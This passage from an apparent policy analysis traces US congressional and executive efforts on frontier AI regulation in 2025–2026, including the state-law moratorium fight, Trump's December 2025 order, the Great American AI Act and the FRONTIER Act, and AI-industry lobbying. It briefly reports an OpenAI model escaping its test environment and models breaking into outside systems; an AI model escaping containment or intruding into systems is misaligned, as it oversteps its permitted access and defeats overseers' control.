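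The timing of the bills also counts against the idea that executive action reduced interest in legislating. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft the same week as the June order and introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month. Three more proposals appeared in the ten weeks after the accord. Alarm about Mythos, and later about models breaking into outside systems, seems to have driven both the executive measures and the bills, but a president can sign an order much faster than Congress can pass a law.

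The testing agreements and the accord may themselves be partly results of Congress's failure to legislate. In *Power without Persuasion* (2003), the political scientist William Howell argued that presidents act alone more often when Congress is too divided to pass laws or to overturn a president's actions. The view that voluntary testing took the law's place is weakest for 2023 and most of 2024, because the government had no agreement to test anyone's models until August 2024. Later that year, Cruz opposed the bill to make the AI Safety Institute permanent because he disliked Biden's approach to regulation, not because he thought the institute had already solved the problem.

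The view is more convincing for the lame-duck session of 2026, because the accord gives leaders who want to delay a respectable reason to do so. The task force has until mid-February 2027, 120 days from 15 October, to settle how the government should handle AI. The companies' internal standards are due two weeks before that. Anyone who wants to see the results before voting on a mandate would have to leave the vote to the next Congress.

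## The 2025 attempts to override state AI laws without a federal standard

In 2025, while government testers worked with AI companies by agreement, much of the debate about AI in Congress was over state laws. Republican leaders tried twice to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules, first through the budget bill and then through the annual defence bill. The budget version would have imposed no federal duties on developers in place of the state rules, and it was never clear what the defence version would have contained.

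In 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute proposed a moratorium, a fixed period in which states could not enforce AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Lawmakers in 45 states had taken up nearly 600 AI bills in 2025 by May, The Markup (2025) reported.

### The House version

Brett Guthrie, the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill that carried Trump's tax cuts. The text that reached the House floor, given in DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025), barred states and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could still enforce laws with criminal penalties and general laws that did not single out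 AI, such as those against fraud. The committee approved the bill 30–24 on party lines. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, its senior Democrat, had tried to remove the moratorium, which he called a "giveaway to big tech".

Supporters chose a budget bill because senators cannot filibuster it. But under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that affects the budget only incidentally. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser, judges whether the objection is valid. If it is, keeping the provision takes 60 votes.

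The House bill therefore paired the moratorium with $500 million to modernise federal computer systems. Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act a year later, told the committee that the moratorium was "a necessary term and condition" of spending that money. The link was weak, because a state law on chatbots has little effect on how a federal agency replaces its computers.

The House passed the bill 215–214 on 22 May. Members were voting on the whole tax package, so the result is poor evidence of their views on AI. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no had she known. A no vote from her would have defeated the bill.

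### The Senate rewrite

In his Senate committee's text of 5 June, Ted Cruz turned the ban into a condition for states to receive funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays for internet networks in places that lack them. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* that the new money was "a fig leaf" to get past the Byrd rule.

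The parliamentarian cleared the provision on the weekend of 21 June but reopened it within days to consider how much funding a state would lose by keeping its AI laws. Cruz said only the state's share of a new $500 million was at risk, while Maria Cantwell said the text endangered the whole programme, worth about $42 billion. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, also saw a problem with the provision's effect on existing grants. On 27 June the parliamentarian allowed a narrower version tied to the $500 million.

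That ruling kept the moratorium in the bill but weakened it. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* pointed out that California and New York might decide that regulating AI was worth the lost money. Their proposed laws were the ones that most concerned frontier developers.

| Version | Length | States affected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | 10 years | All | House approval, 215–214 |
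| First Senate text, 5 June | 10 years | Those seeking BEAD money | Rewrite after talks with the parliamentarian |
| Narrower Senate text, late June | 10 years | Those seeking part of a new $500 million | Removal by the Senate, 99–1 |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, 29 June | 5 years, with exemptions | Those seeking part of the $500 million | Withdrawal before a vote |

### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

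Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the ban would undo state protections for children and for musicians in her state, where the ELVIS Act restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. She had suggested a two-year pause, which Cruz dismissed, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on five years, with exemptions for laws covering subjects such as child safety online and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness.

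The exemptions protected a state law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) thought this wording would probably fail to protect the laws it was meant to exempt and would produce a great deal of litigation. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal, arguing that it named particular kinds of law within a broad exemption that already covered consumer protection and civil rights.

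Blackburn abandoned the agreement the next day. In a statement published by Tech Policy Press, she said that until Congress passed its own laws on children's safety and online privacy, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". She was willing to let federal law override state law, but wanted Congress to pass the federal law first.

### What the 99–1 vote shows

Blackburn and Cantwell offered an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted it at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis opposed, according to the Senate Press Gallery (2025). Cruz voted for the amendment. The Senate then passed the budget bill 51–50 without the moratorium, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

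The margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. In the week before the vote, Transformer named six Republican senators who had expressed dissatisfaction with it and two who were uncertain, but 52 Republicans voted to remove it. Cruz had already withdrawn the compromise, so senators who would have accepted a five-year pause could choose only between the ten-year version and nothing. Axios (2025) reported that Cruz suggested a voice vote, which would not have recorded individual positions, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* (Brodkin, 2025) reported that Cruz had said many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter".

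Cruz maintained that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). That seems too confident. Republicans held 53 seats, and an amendment to strike fails on a tie. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed him, Cruz could lose three Republicans but not four. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin were among the strongest opponents of the original ban, and Susan Collins of Maine co-sponsored the amendment to remove it. If all four had also rejected the compromise, it would have failed even with Blackburn's support. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Woolf that everyone "realised that the votes weren't there".

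The vote is therefore good evidence that a ban without federal protections could not win a Senate majority that summer. It is weak evidence that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI, since Blackburn had agreed to a five-year ban two days earlier, and it does not show that they opposed preemption under a federal standard. Cantwell said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that the result would let senators work together on "a new federal framework".

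### The defence bill

After the July defeat, Guthrie promised to keep trying, saying "hopefully we're gonna have to have state preemption in the end", according to Inside Privacy. By mid-November House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led the effort to prevent regulation in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Trump publicly called for "one Federal Standard".

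The defence bill was a natural choice because most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT's release had taken place in it, as Kraus (2026) found in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. But unlike a budget bill, it can be filibustered, so it needed Democratic votes in the Senate. Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors opposed the addition. John Thune called it "controversial" and told Fox News that the White House was looking for something that "preserves states' rights".

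On 2 December Scalise told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure and that its supporters were looking at other places. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) noted that it was unclear what the measure would have said. This made a compromise harder, because a senator worried about children's safety or deepfakes could not check whether the measure would spare state laws on those subjects. Leaders also had little reason to endanger military funding for a proposal that nearly every senator had voted against five months earlier. Congress passed the defence bill that month with many AI provisions but no ban on state AI laws.

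### Trump's order of 11 December 2025

Nine days after Scalise's announcement, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the order relied on lawsuits, federal money and a request for legislation. According to the text published by the White House, the attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force could argue, for example, that a state law unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations displaced it.

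The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list were to lose access to some remaining BEAD money, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies would consider withholding discretionary grants from states with such laws unless the states agreed not to enforce them while receiving the money. Trump was thus using broadband funds to pressure states less than six months after the Senate had voted to remove a similar condition from the budget bill.

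The order also told Trump's advisers to draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state laws, which led to a White House framework in March 2026. The draft was to exempt state laws on child safety, most aspects of data centres and computing infrastructure, and how state governments buy and use AI. These exceptions applied only to the proposed law, so a state child-safety law could still face a lawsuit or cost the state a grant.

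In August 2026 the Justice Department backed a suit by Elon Musk's xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reported that the order had singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", and that a federal proposal in July 2026 singled it out again after Colorado had repealed it.

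The order required the Commerce Secretary's list to include state laws that might force developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. If courts accepted a broad version of this First Amendment argument, companies could also use it against federal reporting duties, including those in an evaluation mandate, because the amendment binds Congress too. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider adopting a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

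### The case for national uniformity

A developer generally sells the same model in every state, so one state's rules can shape a product used across the country. Supporters of preemption argue that this makes AI a matter for Congress, which has constitutional power over interstate commerce. Sen. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that the country could not have "a patchwork of 50 states". Sam Altman told Cruz that it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI would comply with 50 sets of rules. Rep. Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, thought large companies might be able to comply but small ones would not.

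Obernolte also argued that a moratorium would preserve Congress's freedom to legislate even before it had a standard ready, because the more AI laws states passed, the more resistance a national one would meet. He told a House hearing covered by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, that state legislatures "feel a creative ownership over their frameworks" and had obstructed a federal privacy law to protect them. History gives him some support, since disagreement over preemption helped defeat recent federal privacy bills (Kohler, 2025, *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?*).

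But a pause would also have removed much of the pressure on Congress to act. Companies with ten years free of state rules would have had little reason to accept federal ones. Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, told the same hearing that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI on their own. Europe, however, had adopted common rules, so its example is a better argument for a federal law than for a moratorium.

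### The case for state authority

Defenders of state laws pointed to Congress's inaction. Blackburn listed the protections that Congress had failed to pass and told the Senate, "But you know who has passed it? It is our states." Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, objected that the moratorium offered "nothing in return at the federal level". If AI had turned out to be more dangerous than expected during the ten-year moratorium, states would have had to wait for Congress to lift it before they could respond.

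They also dispute the size of the patchwork of state laws. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* warned of nearly 1,000 pending state bills, but the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, replied that most state bills never become law. Eric Lucero, a Republican state lawmaker in Minnesota, pointed out that many industries already face rules that vary by place. Kohler found that states had generally shown restraint, mainly to attract AI companies.

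Many defenders of state laws also want a federal law. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, favoured limited federal rules on national security and interstate commerce, with states free to handle harms to their own residents. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

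The case for uniform rules is strongest for frontier models, since a developer cannot easily train a separate one for each state. States have the strongest claim to regulate local uses of AI and harms such as deepfakes. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) cites an analysis by the consumer group Public Citizen, which found that the moratorium would have blocked at least 200 laws on subjects such as deepfakes and self-driving vehicles. Because California and New York had not yet enacted their frontier laws when the Senate voted in July 2025, the moratorium would at first have mostly blocked laws for which the case for uniformity was weaker. A federal evaluation mandate would cover the part of AI policy that Paxton was willing to leave to Congress.

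### What the fight did to the prospects for a mandate

The moratorium fight probably took little time away from work on a federal testing mandate. Hawley and Blumenthal did not introduce their testing bill until September 2025, and Cruz, whose committee received it, opposed even voluntary federal guidance. He would have been unlikely to spend the summer on a mandate even without the moratorium. But the fight occupied Guthrie, Scalise, Cruz and Cantwell, whose agreement any federal AI law would have needed, and gave them little practice in negotiating what such a law should require.

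The attempts did lasting damage to trust. Supporters had twice tried to put preemption into bills that their colleagues could hardly vote down, and Trump had then acted without Congress. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, called the defence-bill effort "another rushed attempt to sneak preemption through Congress", according to MLex's *US AI policy group celebrates state AI law preemption dropping from NDAA* (2025). Opponents had good reason to suspect that the next federal AI bill would also be a way to remove state laws. Even ARI, which wanted mandatory audits, opposed the Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 because it would override state laws.

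The defeats also led supporters of preemption to offer concessions. In May 2025, Obernolte had defended a ten-year ban on state AI laws that placed no duties on developers, while Lori Trahan argued against it. Thirteen months later, they published a joint draft that combined duties for large developers with a three-year bar on state laws about AI development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Members who wanted a federal evaluation mandate could now offer to support preemption in exchange, although many of their allies no longer trusted preemption's supporters.

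## The 2026 bargain: a federal standard in exchange for overriding state laws

In 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan tried to pass an evaluation mandate through a compromise in which Republicans would accept federal duties for frontier developers and Democrats would accept a federal override of some state AI laws. The resulting bill had the most detailed mandate in the House, but by December neither of the committees that received it had voted on it.

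Some people blame preemption, because it turned unions, civil-liberties groups and AI safety groups against a bill whose audits many of them wanted. Others reply that Republicans would not have supported any mandate without preemption. According to Bullock, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to co-sponsor an override of state laws before he persuaded Trahan. He needed a Democrat because Republicans could not pass preemption on their own. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued that preemption would take a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

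### The White House framework and Blackburn's draft

The White House published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence on 20 March 2026, as Trump's order of December 2025 had required. The administration's earlier AI documents had mostly set out strategy, but this one asked Congress to pass laws, according to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*. Its recommendations were not binding. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) lists six priorities, none of which is compulsory testing of frontier models: child safety, community protections, free speech, innovation, workforce readiness and preemption.

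Lawyers described the scope of the preemption differently. Crossan and colleagues called it "targeted", while Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) called it "broad" and described a light-touch approach that would rely on existing agencies. Either way, the White House was offering Democrats some protection for children but little on frontier models. In April, Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) gave a federal standard "long odds" of passing that year, as the Iran war, government funding and the midterm elections competed for Congress's time.

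Marsha Blackburn had published a competing draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, two days before the framework. In 2025 she had helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws because Congress had not yet passed protections of its own, and her draft was an attempt to write them. She worked on it with the White House and expected more negotiation, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026).

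Blackburn and the White House both wanted "one federal rulebook", but hers would have demanded much more of AI companies. Alston & Bird found that the notable differences from the White House framework were developer liability, copyright and Section 230. AI companies would have had a legal duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and people harmed by a defective system could have sued its developer. Training a model on copyrighted work without permission would not have counted as fair use. Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, would have expired.

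Blackburn's draft did include mandatory testing. MeriTalk reported that it would require certain developers to take part in an Energy Department programme and submit advanced systems to the department for testing. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, 2026) describes the programme as evaluating advanced systems and collecting data on risks such as loss of control, without specifying whether participation would be mandatory. The plan resembles the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which Blackburn joined as a cosponsor the same month.

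A Republican working with the White House had therefore combined compulsory government testing with a single national rulebook almost three months before Obernolte and Trahan published their draft. The Alliance for a Better Future, quoted in Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, thought the bill could win the broad coalition that a national standard needs. But Blackburn's draft was nearly 300 pages long and gave many groups something to oppose. Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) attacked the copyright rule and a requirement for the Energy Department to study nationalisation. The foundation's head of AI policy, Samuel Hammond, later praised Obernolte and Trahan's bill in July, so the foundation did not object to mandates in general.

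### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Two more Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and two more Democrats, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, joined them. In an opinion article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan argued that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough" because developers build the most advanced systems in one state and sell them in all fifty.

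The main duties would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each would have to publish and follow a safety framework, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The framework would explain how the company judged catastrophic risk, protected its model weights and decided whether to use a model internally or release it. Frontier developers of any size would have to publish a report with each new model and tell CAISI about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

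Large developers would also have to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI. Twice a year, the auditor would check whether the developer was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough. To run this system, CAISI would become a regulator outside NIST, with a budget of $100 million a year for three years. It could charge fees and pay technical experts more than the normal civil-service scale allows.

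CAISI could penalise a company that refused to hire an auditor or withheld records, but Bullock found it unclear what would happen if the auditor judged the company's safeguards inadequate. A developer might be able to pay for the audit, cooperate fully and then ignore the auditor's advice. Trahan's office told him it might fix this in a later version.

In exchange, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. The federal reporting and audit duties would also expire after three years, according to DLA Piper. Congress could renew either the restriction on states or the federal duties without renewing the other.

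### Which state laws would have fallen

The draft defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, adjusting the model's weights and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud. They could also enforce laws that applied to activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model, according to the text quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

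Even the sponsors' explanation caused confusion. Trahan's office acknowledged in a document that the draft would preempt a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The document described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" rather than preempted, but the draft did not make that distinction, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the Illinois law would survive, which is hard to reconcile with the document.

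No earlier federal law had used the phrase "specifically regulating" to override state law, so Bullock had to infer its meaning from similar cases. A narrow reading would override only state laws whose text named AI development as the thing they regulated, while a functional reading would override any state law that had the effect of regulating it. Bullock expected courts to choose the functional reading. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court applied a federal law that stopped states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. It struck down California's ban on selling certain pork because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses' operations.

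Under both readings, the draft would probably have preempted a ban in TRAIGA, Texas's AI governance act, on building an AI system for the purpose of making illegal deepfakes or sexual images of children. The ban concerns the developer's purpose, and the draft's definition of development expressly included choosing a training objective. Bullock thought it was almost certain that the draft would preempt the ban. Texas could still use its general criminal laws against someone who made or shared the images.

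Whether the draft would override Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act was less clear. The act sets child-safety rules for chatbot operators, so on the narrow reading it regulates a product already in use and would survive. But an operator might be able to meet those rules only by retraining or fine-tuning the underlying model. A court that looked at the law's effect could then treat it as an order to change how the model is developed, as the Supreme Court did with the pork ban. Bullock thought the case could go either way, while DLA Piper expected state laws on companion chatbots to survive.

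This uncertainty hurt the draft politically. Parents' groups had little interest in audits of frontier models, but they had good reason to defend chatbot laws like Idaho's, and the draft offered no new child-safety rules in return. Bullock thought most of the AI safety community, and some child-safety advocates, would drop their opposition if the sponsors made clear that the draft would override only the three frontier laws.

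### Who rejected the draft

The House Democrats' AI commission, which rejected the draft within hours, said the text "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Roll Call. Ted Lieu, one of its three leaders, agreed with Trahan that regulating AI was urgent, but said Congress first had to build a consensus among members and outside groups. Lieu and Valerie Foushee, another of the commission's leaders, did not support the draft even though DLA Piper's list of the bipartisan bills in it includes two of his and one of hers.

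The AFL-CIO, the ACLU and ARI all opposed the override of state laws. The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants called the draft a "giveaway to the AI industry", according to the Washington Examiner. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said it would trade away state protections "for nothing in return". The 2025 moratorium did offer nothing in return, but this draft would require audits and incident reports. Her complaint is fairer if it means that people who care about child safety or civil rights would lose state laws on those subjects and gain federal rules on a different one.

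J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen objected that the new duties would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them. The draft authorised money for CAISI, but Congress would still have had to provide it in a spending bill.

Industry was not satisfied either. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, objected that the "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets. Preemption also put off some Republicans, including Chip Roy, a Texas conservative who called it a "non-starter". Scalise wanted to override state laws, but he was still looking to Guthrie's committee for a bill.

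### Why safety groups opposed audits they wanted

ARI wanted mandatory audits, yet it began an advertising campaign against preemption in Massachusetts before Trahan had released the draft. Its president, Brad Carson, thought the draft would turn the current floor of state laws into a federal ceiling, which he called a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, supported the licensed auditors and thought it riskier to do without them. He still opposed the draft because, he told Roll Call, a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

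Their strongest reason was that the draft would have stopped states from passing stronger AI laws between 2027 and 2029. California, New York and Illinois had passed modest first versions, and Bullock expected states to go further in those years as the dangers became harder to deny. States had also found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a federal law written for the models of 2026 might stay unchanged long after it became too weak.

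Those willing to override state laws in exchange for a federal standard argued that the federal government needed to start building expertise. Bullock, who credits part of this argument to Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, writes that AI may create extremely serious national security risks within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, only the federal government will have the staff and constitutional authority to respond. Bullock argues that Congress should create an agency before the emergency, because an agency cannot develop the necessary skill in a few months.

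Illinois's law shows why state audits might not be enough. It requires audits of large developers but gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. The companies choose and pay their auditors, who could compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Under the draft, companies would still have paid their auditors, but CAISI could have set rules on conflicts of interest and withdrawn an auditor's licence. Federal rules could also have improved the safety frameworks that companies publish. Bullock described the framework Elon Musk's xAI published under California's law as "barebones", and California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

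The argument for federal expertise is strong, but it supports only the federal standard, not overriding state laws. CAISI could hire experts and license auditors while California went on enforcing its own law. Preemption was useful for winning Republican votes, so its value depended on whether it would win enough. The federal standard also depended on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had generally been sceptical about AI safety. Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal framework for frontier AI that anyone had published, but that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

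Safety groups therefore helped stop the draft in its original form, though it might not have passed even with their support. House leaders had not adopted it, and Obernolte and Trahan had published it to collect criticism. The objections had a clearer effect on the next version.

### From the FRONTIER Act to Trahan's revision

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, after seven weeks of consultation. They kept the draft's provisions on oversight of frontier models and dropped its sections on subjects such as the workforce and scientific research. Houchin, still a co-sponsor, cited the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to Trahan's office.

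The sponsors also narrowed preemption. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for incident reporting, independent audits and verification, or transparency about catastrophic risk. It preserved laws protecting minors, laws on how people use AI, and laws that apply to everyone. The Texas and Idaho laws would probably have survived. Bullock had asked for a similar exchange, with federal rules on frontier models replacing state rules on the same subject.

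| Version | State laws it would override | Duration of the override | Republican sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, 4 June | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model | Three years | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin |
| FRONTIER Act, 23 July | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | No end date | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin |
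| Trahan's revision, 19 November | No stricter state laws | Not applicable | None announced |

The change won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the June draft because its preemption of state laws was too broad. It backed the July bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an AI safety group, considered the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft. All three Republican sponsors stayed, so Trahan gained this support without visibly losing any from Republicans.

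Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that preemption would begin immediately, while the market for private auditors would take years to develop. During that time, companies could be free of state rules without facing a working federal system. The override had become narrower, but it no longer expired after three years. The sponsors had also left out the June draft's protection for employees who report violations.

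Delaying the override would have resolved the objection about timing. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on AI auditing, praised the bill but wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. The bill gave the new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write the licensing rules, and verifiers would then have needed time to apply and begin work. Republicans would have given up little by waiting until verifiers were working, if they expected the federal system to succeed.

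The July bill also contained a provision that the White House had reason to dislike. It would have made the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Those orders would have been subject to time limits, hearings and court review. Six weeks earlier, the administration had used export controls to force Anthropic's models off the market without any of these limits. The bill would have given the White House more information but might have reduced its freedom to act.

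On 19 November, about two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan released a summary of her updated FRONTIER Act, according to Targeted News Service. The revision made the federal standard a minimum rather than a maximum by leaving stronger state laws in force. The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act followed the same approach, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

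Obernolte does not appear to have publicly accepted the change, but he had not publicly rejected it either. He and Trahan had presented both earlier versions together, but she released this one alone and had yet to publish the full text. His support would be surprising, because a federal floor allows a patchwork of state rules to continue. He and his Republican colleagues had promoted the July bill as a set of uniform national standards that would avoid such a patchwork, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

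### What each side needed

The Republican sponsors needed one set of rules for frontier developers across the country, and in exchange they would accept audits and penalties. Most of the safety groups, unions and Democrats who opposed the June draft wanted federal duties backed by enforcement, with states free to go further. No text could fully satisfy both sides, because rules can't be uniform nationwide if states can add to them. Any agreement therefore had to limit the override of state laws to a few subjects, give it an end date or delay its start.

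The July bill came closest, using the first of those limits, but it dropped the end date and did not delay the start. A version with all three might have won over ARI as well as Public Knowledge, though it would not have satisfied anyone who opposed preemption on principle. Preemption would also have taken effect as soon as the president signed the bill, while the audits depended on officials writing good rules and enforcing them for years. Democrats would have had to give up state laws immediately and trust the Trump administration to follow through on the audits.

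Preemption therefore explains much of the opposition in June, when the proposed preemption extended well beyond frontier safety. It explains less after July, when the bill still did not advance even though its sponsors had addressed the main complaint of several critics. Even a bill that settled the dispute over state laws might have had to wait. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer and none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

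Preemption was not the only way to win individual Republicans' votes. Josh Hawley was among the fiercest opponents of the 2025 moratorium and had written a bill for compulsory testing. Celeste Maloy of Utah put her name to the SAFE AI Act, which leaves stronger state laws in place. It is more plausible that the leaders who control the agenda required preemption, since Scalise and Ted Cruz both wanted federal law to override state rules. But House leaders did not take up the bill Obernolte offered them in July, even though it had preemption, three Republican sponsors and the support of some former critics.

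## The view that industry lobbying and campaign money stopped it

On this view, AI companies and their investors used lobbying and election spending to keep any mandate from reaching a vote. They are among the richest interests in American politics, and a mandate would apply to almost nobody else. Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants tighter limits on political money, makes the broad case in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). It found that AI developers and a few executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the 2026 midterms. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.

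On this view, companies could have stopped a mandate without bribing legislators or changing their minds. A mandate would impose heavy costs on a handful of companies and spread its benefits thinly over the whole public, so the companies have far more reason to organise. They also need to stop a bill at only one stage, and a committee chair who never schedules a markup can block it as effectively as a Senate majority.

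Donors also get a hearing more easily. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of them campaign donors, but told only some of the offices about the donations. Senior officials made themselves available more than three times as often in the offices that were told. In 2026 the White House invited the heads of the largest AI companies to discuss both the August testing framework and the September accord, so they had little need of donations to get a hearing.

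### What the companies spent on lobbying

Companies that lobby Congress file quarterly reports on how much they spent and which subjects and bills they discussed, but they do not have to disclose what they asked for. A company that lists the Hawley–Blumenthal bill may have wanted senators to pass it, weaken it or drop it. The spending totals also cover everything the company lobbies about. Meta's total includes lobbying on children's safety and privacy, and the total for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, includes lobbying on export rules.

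The AI specialists still spent little on lobbying in 2024. OpenAI reported about $1.8 million for the year, Anthropic about $700,000 and Nvidia about $600,000, while Meta reported about $24 million. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent a little over $1 million in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million in the same period, similar to earlier years. Anthropic alone was by then spending more than Nvidia (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*).

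OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying from July to September 2026, 61 percent more than in the same months of 2025, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. The three had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

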